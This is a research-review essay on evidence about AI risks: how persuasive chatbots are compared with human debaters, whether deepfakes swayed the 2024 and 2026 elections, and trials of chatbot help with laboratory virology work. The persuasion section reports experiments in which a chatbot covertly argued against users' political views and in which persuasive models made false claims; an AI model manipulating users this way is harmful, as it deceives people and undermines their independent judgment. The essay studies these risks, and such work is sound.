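In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested whether any human could be as persuasive as AI. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants discussed a UK policy by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which. The researchers gave the human persuaders money and time to prepare. Some of these persuaders were debaters, who also had a say in which issues they argued. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

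| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed but did not close the gap.

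Limiting the AI to the debaters' message length and speed reduced its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims in the AI's conversations from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims was a very good predictor of how far people moved. The AI seems to win by supplying more information faster, which requires no knowledge of the voter.

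*Just the Facts* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on whether an AI system could argue people out of a conspiracy belief. Shorter replies, an open warning that the AI would try to persuade, and instructions to provide facts without trying to persuade all left the AI's persuasive effect largely intact. Only a ban on evidence and reasoned counterargument weakened it sharply.

The claims do not have to be true to persuade. In the *Levers* experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions got 30% of their claims wrong, compared with 16% on average. The false claims did not seem to make those models persuasive, since telling a model to invent facts did not help it. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that participants could barely tell when their partner was wrong. Such a conversation might therefore both persuade and misinform a voter.

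AI also changed behaviour more than human canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Donating meant giving up real money, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from voting.

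A reassuring finding can also go out of date quickly. In May 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reported that two versions of Claude were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Ten months later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported that seven newer models, tested on 19,145 people, were more persuasive than the advertisements.

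### How long the effect lasts

Persuasion matters little to an election if it wears off before the vote. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition fees by about 13 points immediately after the conversation, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. A video of a teacher making the same case had a similar effect, which faded at a similar rate.

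Most of the effect disappears over longer periods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. So this link is weak for a campaign that talks to voters a year before an election, but it holds well enough for one that talks to them in the last fortnight.

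### Reaching the voter

Nearly all the people in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot, unlike voters. In 2025, Chen and colleagues followed the political scientist John Zaller in treating whether people receive a message as a separate problem from whether they accept it. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat about a political issue and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If 5 in every 100 conversations produce a lasting change of mind, as in their survey, persuading one voter costs about $74, or $48 if people are recruited through a paid survey site. The team put the equivalent cost for campaign video ads at $100.

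Chatbots look cheaper on these figures because Chen and colleagues discounted only the effect of advertisements. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would carry over. With the experts' median, the same arithmetic gives a cost of about $7 per voter for advertisements, far below the $48 to $74 for chatbots. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions, and their estimate is better read as a sign that nobody knows which method is cheaper.

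The evidence on scale is more solid. Of the 8,253 people who saw a version of the advertisement that offered $1 for a chat, 73, or fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. With a five-point effect, that comes to about four changed minds for every 10,000 people who saw the advertisement. A better chatbot would raise that number a little, but a better way of getting people to talk to it would raise it much more.

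A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this difficulty, because people already use its product. The worry is that it could quietly steer them over many conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues left open whether small shifts would build up with repeated use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a stronger version of that idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

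Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. That seems right for covert steering. The effect may have been small because economic policy seldom comes up when people ask for recipes and help with emails, or because a chatbot persuades less well when it has to hide what it is doing.

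The result is less reassuring about people who start the discussion themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot which party has the better tax plan has chosen something close to the open conversation, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A one-point shift could also decide a very close vote if it reached most of the electorate, but a company would have to be willing to cause that shift and able to keep it secret.

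Campaigns are trying to reach more voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns in the 2026 midterms that used AI to text with voters, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as inside them, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. One explanation is that most voters don't reply. If so, the weak link is reach, and campaigns could improve it without better models.

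### What can be retired

The evidence justifies retiring the claim that giving a language model a voter's background, party and stated opinions makes it much more persuasive than the same model without them. "Much more" could reasonably mean two points or more, since both large experiments with language models suggest a benefit of less than one point. The record should include two limits of those experiments: the newest models date from the spring of 2025, and nobody gave them a long private history of the person. It should also include Tappin and colleagues' result on immigration, as a reason to check issues on which different groups respond to opposite arguments.

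A rule against feeding voter files to chatbots may still be a good privacy law, for the reasons the ICO gave, but it would leave roughly 95% of the persuasion in place. A developer would learn more about political risk by measuring how much its model changes people's views in an ordinary conversation, and how much of what it tells them is false, than by testing whether it can exploit personal data.

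Persuasion by conversation has to stay on the list, even for a company that, like OpenAI, has moved it out of its main framework. It needs its own threat model, in which a campaign, a government or a chatbot company draws large numbers of voters into long political conversations in the last weeks before an election. Experiments already support the claims that such conversations change minds and that some of the change lasts for weeks. The uncertain link is whether enough voters will take part. Researchers can measure that directly by tracking how many people reply to a campaign's AI texts and how long they keep talking.

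## Reading an absence of harm: deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Researchers could test microtargeting by giving some people a tailored message and others a general one, but they can't run the same election with and without deepfakes. The evidence against the deepfake scenario is therefore mostly that the predicted disaster didn't happen, which is harder to interpret than the result of a trial.

### The forecasts

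In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces". It added that AI was amplifying distorted information that could destabilise societies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* quotes this warning and notes that similar warnings appeared in headlines at the time.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) collected other forecasts made before the votes, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They also cited a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, so there were many opportunities for the predicted harm to occur.

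Predicting an "Armageddon" leaves out who would act, what they would do and how much harm would follow, so almost any outcome short of calm could seem to confirm it. A testable version is that a campaign, a foreign government or a lone prankster uses AI during 2024 to fake a recording of a candidate. The fake reaches many voters, and enough of them believe it and change their vote or stay at home to reverse the result of a national election.

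Some researchers predicted that this would not happen. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the Knight essay, had argued that the hard part of an influence operation is getting false material in front of people, and that AI only makes the material cheaper to produce. Simon had published a similar argument with colleagues in 2023. They deserve some credit for taking a position before the results came in.

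### What researchers found afterwards

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. For each case, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Campaigning was the most common of these uses, and 19 of the 22 cases involving campaign material seemed meant to improve it rather than mislead anyone. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out typed messages. Chatbots that gave voters wrong answers also counted as non-deceptive, though wrong answers can still do harm. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the other 35 were attempts at political deception.

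A photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor could have reproduced any of the deceptive cases for a few hundred dollars at most. One case turned out to be a video of a hired stage actor, made without AI. This evidence about marginal risk suggests that AI added little to any single fake. It is weaker evidence about volume, because saving a few hundred dollars per fake matters a great deal to someone who wants to make ten thousand, though nobody in the database seems to have done that.

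Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 78 is surprisingly few and that the database may be missing many cases. A separate list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023. Both lists can include only fakes that somebody noticed.

Other records show that AI-made items were a small share of election misinformation. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI-made items in its collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. A cheap fake is genuine footage edited or relabelled without AI, such as a clip of Kamala Harris slowed down to make her seem to slur her words. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) reports Meta's statement that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Russian operatives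 hired an actress to accuse Harris of a hit-and-run.

### Slovakia and New Hampshire

Two cases fit the feared pattern better than the rest. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording spread on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. Slovakia restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made a rebuttal harder to spread. Robert Fico's party, Smer, then beat Šimečka's by about five percentage points.

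Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided this election, though people often cite it as the first case. To open a gap of five points, the recording would have had to move about one voter in forty from Šimečka's party to Fico's. Two exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, but that is weak evidence that the recording changed the result, because the people polled had already voted and any votes it changed should have shown up in the polls too. A smaller effect is quite possible, and it could matter in a country governed by coalitions.

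The second case came in January 2024, just before the New Hampshire primary, when robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats to "save your vote" for the general election. This was the first known use of voice cloning on a significant scale to discourage Americans from voting, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). A political consultant had commissioned the audio from a New Orleans street magician, who said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar to make.

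Biden won the primary comfortably as a write-in candidate. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call kept many people at home, because listeners would have had to believe that the president was calling to tell them not to vote. They also point out that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording. The consultant would have had to hire someone in either case. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days of the calls and fined the consultant $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

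### What no cases in sixty elections can show

About sixty countries held national elections in 2024, and nobody has established that a deepfake decided any of them. Suppose that every election has the same probability *p* of a decisive deepfake, and that the elections are independent of each other. The probability of getting through all sixty without one is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

If *p* were 5%, the chance of a clean record would be about 4.6%, and it would be even lower if *p* were higher. A statistician would therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5%.

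The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event's probability is roughly 3/*n*. The three comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so *np* is about 3.

Even a 5% upper limit allows for deepfakes deciding three elections in a year like 2024. The limit also depends on all sixty elections being equally exposed, but a deepfake can only decide a close one. If just ten of them were close, the limit for close elections is about 26%. It is also doubtful that the elections were independent, because the same few companies' tools and rules applied almost everywhere, so the sixty elections provide less information than sixty independent trials would.

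The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a decisive deepfake. If someone notices a decisive case only with probability *d*, the record limits *p* × *d* rather than *p*, and the upper limit on *p* becomes 3/(*nd*).

| Chance that a decisive case comes to light | Upper limit on the rate, after none in 60 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

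On the bottom row, the clean record places no limit on the rate at all.

### How a decisive fake could escape notice

In a hypothetical election with 100,000 voters, one candidate is ahead by 300 votes. A fake recording reaches 10,000 people and causes 200 of them to switch from the leading candidate to the other. That changes the margin by 400 votes and reverses the result. Each candidate's share changes by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to detect reliably with a poll of a thousand people, since such a poll can easily be wrong by three points. Ballots are secret, and many of the 200 could not say what had changed their minds.

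A surprising election result wouldn't show that a deepfake had swayed voters either. Open Measures' *After the Vote* notes that Democratic candidates did better in the November 2026 US midterms than the polls had suggested. Polls miss for many reasons, and such a gap cannot be traced to one video.

A fake may also pass as real. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 articles under their names. Legitimate outlets had published some of the articles before OpenAI caught them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A fake that circulates only in private messages would be even harder to find.

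The value of *d* depends on the claim being tested. If a forged recording had reached half a country and wiped out a ten-point lead, thousands of journalists would have written about it, so *d* is close to 1 and the record of 2024 is good evidence that this didn't happen. For a forgery that shifted a few hundred votes in a tight race, *d* may be a few per cent, and the same record is very weak evidence.

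### Why 2024 was quiet

Even where the absence of observed harm is informative, it has at least four proposed explanations, which lead to different expectations about later elections.

Kapoor and Narayanan favour the explanation that cheap fakes had already met the demand. They argue that false stories mostly succeed with people who already agree with them and who care little about production quality, so additional fakes compete for the same audience. The ratios of cheap fakes to deepfakes fit this explanation well, as does the false story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. Donald Trump and JD Vance spread that story in speeches, and AI images only illustrated it afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument applies best to polarised countries with close races, where both sides already reach their voters.

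Simon and Altay put more weight on how hard it is to persuade anyone. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. The 2024 election cycle cost more than $15 billion, and advertising of every kind had to work against party loyalties that people often form early in life.

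Deepfakes can sway opinion as effectively as real media, according to a Utah Valley University study reported in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This finding is consistent with Simon and Altay's argument. If real campaign material barely moves votes in the field, an equally persuasive deepfake will barely move them either. The conversational persuasion described in the previous section is a more serious challenge to their argument, though it works through long exchanges rather than forged clips.

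A third possibility is that the tools of 2024 were immature. This is plausible for video, but less so for audio, since the Biden imitation was good enough to cause a scandal. People have also made this argument before. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar alarms around OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, the 2020 US election and Meta's release of its LLaMA model in 2023. The feared wave did not arrive in any of these cases, and each time somebody could say that the next tool would bring it, which makes the series look degenerating in Lakatos's terms.

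The last explanation is that precautions worked. Sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections, many requiring disclaimers. OpenAI stopped users from generating images of real people, and OpenAI and Meta together refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and outright bans "all mattered".

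This raises what people often call the prevention paradox, in which a precaution looks less necessary the better it works. A town that builds a flood wall and stays dry may decide that it wasted its money. (Some writers prefer "preparedness paradox", because the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined "prevention paradox" for a measure that helps a population a lot but each person very little.) The paradox is a good reason not to treat a quiet year as proof that the danger was imaginary. But people can also use it to excuse any failed forecast, since somebody always took some precaution.

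The precautions taken in 2024 certainly had gaps. In *Fake Image Factories*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 prompts on popular image generators, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. Tuquero's colleagues easily got Meta's AI to produce images that would have supported the pet-eating story. The number of refused requests is also a poor measure of prevented harm, because many of those users presumably wanted a joke. Rules about AI also cannot explain why cheap fakes did not cause a disaster either, since most of the rules did not cover them.

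The explanations predict different things about what happens when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| Explanation | If tools improve | If precautions lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap fakes already met the demand | Little change | Little change |
| Persuasion is hard | Little change | Little change |
| The tools were immature | More harm | Little change |
| Precautions worked | Little change, if they keep up | More harm |

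To tell the top two rows apart, researchers could show voters the same false claim as a cheap fake, as a deepfake or not at all. If both fakes change opinions by the same amount, crude methods were already good enough. If neither changes opinions, persuasion is the obstacle. To test the bottom row, researchers could compare similar places with different rules, such as American states with and without deepfake laws, provided they decide beforehand which harm to measure.

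### Two years later, with better tools and more money

The 2026 midterms changed several of these conditions at once. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, began counting ads made or enhanced with AI. It reported 33 in May. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October the count reached 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put total spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

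These figures measure the use of AI in ads. The researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they missed the ones in which AI was hard to spot. Some of the growth may also come from a more thorough search, since the project described its May count as "a new line of analysis", but that can hardly explain a thousands-fold increase. The spending figures show what sponsors paid to run the ads, so they are a fair guide to the ads' reach but not to how viewers voted. The category also includes any ad enhanced with AI tools, not only deepfakes.

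But many were deepfakes in the full sense. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most frequent targets. One group posted six AI-made ads mocking him within days. In one, a lifelike Talarico called Jesus "a radical feminist", according to PolitiFact. The Senate Republicans' official account posted another deepfake, which showed him reading out his old tweets.

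Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that after heavy losses, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) also suggested that the ads had not swayed the vote. Earlier in the year, strategists had said that the ads seemed to be working, according to a Reuters review carried by The Express Tribune (2026).

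Election results are poor evidence for either opinion. About 90% of the AI-made ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, and the Democrats took both chambers of Congress. That rules out an effect strong enough to outweigh everything else that year, but not an effect of one point. Without the ads, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the ads had annoyed people and backfired. To find out, a campaign would have to show an AI-made ad in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional ad with the same message in others. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a September study in which consumers preferred human-made ads, but the study didn't measure the ads' effect on votes, and people can be persuaded by an ad they dislike.

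The midterms weaken two of the explanations for 2024, that the tools were immature and that precautions worked. If immature tools had been the only obstacle, better tools and far more money should have produced some visible upheaval. Precautions were also incomplete. By 2026 about 30 states restricted deepfakes in campaigns, but there was no federal rule, and ads without an AI disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending Wesleyan had found by September. A great deal of AI-made material got through without causing the predicted disaster.

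False stories about the vote spread mostly without AI. Open Measures, which monitored social media around election day, saw thousands of accounts cite real power cuts and machine errors as proof of fraud, then cite misread voting data. The rumours faded after Trump told reporters that he was willing to accept the results. This is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan's account would predict, since people who wanted a story of fraud built one from whatever was available, and a politician they trusted did more than any filter to calm them.

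Still, 2026 was mainly a test of openly partisan ads, most of them from known sponsors and many of them obvious mockery. It provided little evidence about a covert forgery released two days before a close vote, which is what people feared after Slovakia. The record justifies retiring the claim that deepfakes will visibly upend national elections by fooling large numbers of voters. The late forgery in a tight race should stay on a watch list at a lower estimated risk, because there is little evidence against it and making one costs about a dollar.

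### Doubting what is real

Some critics reply that the existing counts measure the wrong thing. Voters who know that any recording might be fake may stop believing genuine ones, and a politician caught on tape can then claim the recording is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported this worry among experts before the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a broader worry among election officials, that AI-generated content will undermine public trust in the election system. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the liar's dividend is a real danger but treat it as a separate problem.

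A politician with something to hide could get voters to dismiss true evidence as fake, and this risk needs its own threat model. AI contributes only the general knowledge that convincing fakes exist. Nobody has to make a deepfake, so the 78 cases and the $187 million don't show how likely this is.

Politicians have tried dismissing unwelcome evidence as AI-generated. Before the 2024 election, Trump said this of a montage of his gaffes and later of a Harris crowd, though both were real. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum, but he still lost badly.

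Experiments give the idea some support. In a 2020 study, the political scientists Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. The fake left more viewers unsure than deceived, and the unsure ones trusted news on social media less. But the researchers did not assign the uncertainty at random, so people who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to doubt the video.

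Daniel Schiff, Kaylyn Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation. The false claim won back support when the report was written but was largely ineffective against video. It did not lower people's general trust in the media. The video result is reassuring, but the data predate the video generators of 2026, and the result depends on people still thinking that video is hard to fake.

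Voters who ask a chatbot whether a clip is real won't get much help. Ahmed reports that in Brennan Center tests between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves.

Warnings about deepfakes could also contribute to doubt about real footage. Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI and elections may reduce people's trust in democracy. An experiment could show one group some deepfakes, a second group only news stories about the danger of deepfakes, and a third group neither, then ask all three whether a set of genuine clips is real. If the second group doubts the clips as much as the first, and more than the third, the warnings alone are enough to cause doubt. Repeating the test every year with new clips would show whether belief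 in real footage is falling.

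## Judging a trial that finds no effect: AI help with biological weapons

Researchers can test fears about AI and biological weapons more directly than fears about deepfakes. To see whether chatbots would help unskilled people make such weapons, they can compare how well two groups do the same laboratory work, one with a chatbot and one without. Several teams have run trials like this. The largest found no statistically clear effect, and people disagree about whether this is because laboratory work is hard or because the chatbots were weak at the time.

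### Early studies of planning

When Dario Amodei gave his warning to the US Senate in July 2023, the public evidence consisted mostly of demonstrations. Soice and colleagues at MIT had published one a month earlier, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four possible pandemic pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. No comparison group used a search engine, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots added to the risk.

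In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, published a study that did have a comparison group. They asked twelve teams of three people to plan a biological attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Experts graded the plans, all of which had serious flaws. Teams with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

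With four teams in each condition, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant. The participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer, so the result partly reflects those refusals.

Days later OpenAI reported a larger study, of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology. Half of each group used GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half used only the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI described this as a mild uplift at most, and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

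That last statement depended on OpenAI's decision to require stronger evidence for each outcome because it had tested many. If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes and AI affects none of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck at the usual 5% level. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction had hidden a worrying result.

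Correcting for multiple comparisons is standard practice, but it makes a real effect easier to miss, which may be the worse error when the harm is a pandemic. The choice of significance threshold doesn't change the size of the experts' gain, which was 0.88 points. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute over thresholds by naming one main outcome before the study began.

Trials with human participants remained rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, which had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

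### Eight weeks at the bench

The threat model requires both a good written plan and somebody who can carry it out. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, tested the second requirement in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

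The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory work. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals were less of a problem than they had been for RAND.

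Participants attended 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, and had to figure out which of the available materials they needed. Three of the five tasks were "core" and together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus cannot replicate by itself and is safe to study. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

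Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered a single main outcome, completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Active Site published the results for the individual tasks alongside the main one.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
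| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was wider (80% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished it about six days earlier. This is decent evidence that the chatbots helped people grow cells, but it is less convincing than a significant result on the main outcome, because Hong and colleagues looked at several tasks in two overlapping sets of people.

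The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each of 21 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few capable people in one group can therefore raise its numbers on a series of steps.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. So the trial's null result is compatible with a small benefit,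 which is the researchers' best estimate.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### What the confidence interval excludes

The width of the 95% confidence interval in this trial depends much more on how many people succeeded than on how many took part.

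The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. To find the interval, statisticians take the logarithm of this ratio and calculate its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The 1/4 and 1/5 come from the four successes with AI and the five without, and make up nearly all of the total. Going 1.96 standard errors above and below the logarithm of 0.79, then converting back, gives a range of 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62.

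The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

Before the trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) forecast that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. A rise to 27% from the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues observed without AI would be a fourfold increase, which the interval excludes. The 27% forecast was also plainly too high, because an interval for the AI group alone runs only from about 2% to 13%.

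However, the forecasters expected AI to raise success from 12% to 27%, a factor of 2.25, which lies inside the interval. The trial shows that they overestimated what novices with AI could do in eight weeks, but not that they overestimated how much AI would help in relative terms. Anyone who cites the trial as refuting the forecasts should specify whether they mean the success rate with AI or the relative benefit.

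### The chance of missing a real effect

The power of a trial is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the true effect has a given size. For two groups of *n* people with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a good approximation is

power ≈ Φ( (p₂ − p₁) / SE − 1.96 ), where SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

SE is the standard error of the difference between the groups, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant.

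With 76 people in each group and true success rates of 6.6% and 27%, the standard error of the difference is about 5.8 percentage points. The 20.4-point difference is 3.5 standard errors, which is 1.54 more than the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. If AI had raised novices' success rate to 27%, the trial would therefore have had about a 94% chance, Φ(1.54), of detecting the effect.

If the true rate doubled from 6.6% to 13.2%, the expected difference would be 6.6 points, or 1.37 standard errors of 4.8 points each. Statistical significance at the 5% level requires 1.96 standard errors, so the trial would have a 28% chance of detecting the doubling, which is Φ(1.37 − 1.96).

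| True success rate with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 13.2% | 28% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 27% | 94% |

If AI doubles a novice's chances, a trial like this one would detect the effect only slightly more than one time in four. Hong and colleagues put the chance of detection at 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which is slightly less than a doubling. Their figure is higher, probably because they tested only for an improvement and not for a difference in either direction.

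The researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, in which case about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. But the work turned out to be much harder for novices than pilot tests and the experts they consulted had suggested. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as it had.

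Nobody had agreed before the trial on the smallest effect that would matter, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. Doubling the number of people able to make a virus might well justify expensive safeguards, even if the number remained small.

The failures with AI provide firmer evidence. Seventy-three of the 77 people with AI did not complete the three tasks, even though they had some of the best models of mid-2025, without filters, and free use of a laboratory. Eight weeks with a chatbot of that period was clearly not enough to make an ordinary student a competent virologist.

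### How a trial differs from an attack

The trial made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or work in secret. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the tasks and kept them separate, so nobody had to use the product of one in the next. They warn against concluding that any participant could have run a complete project alone.

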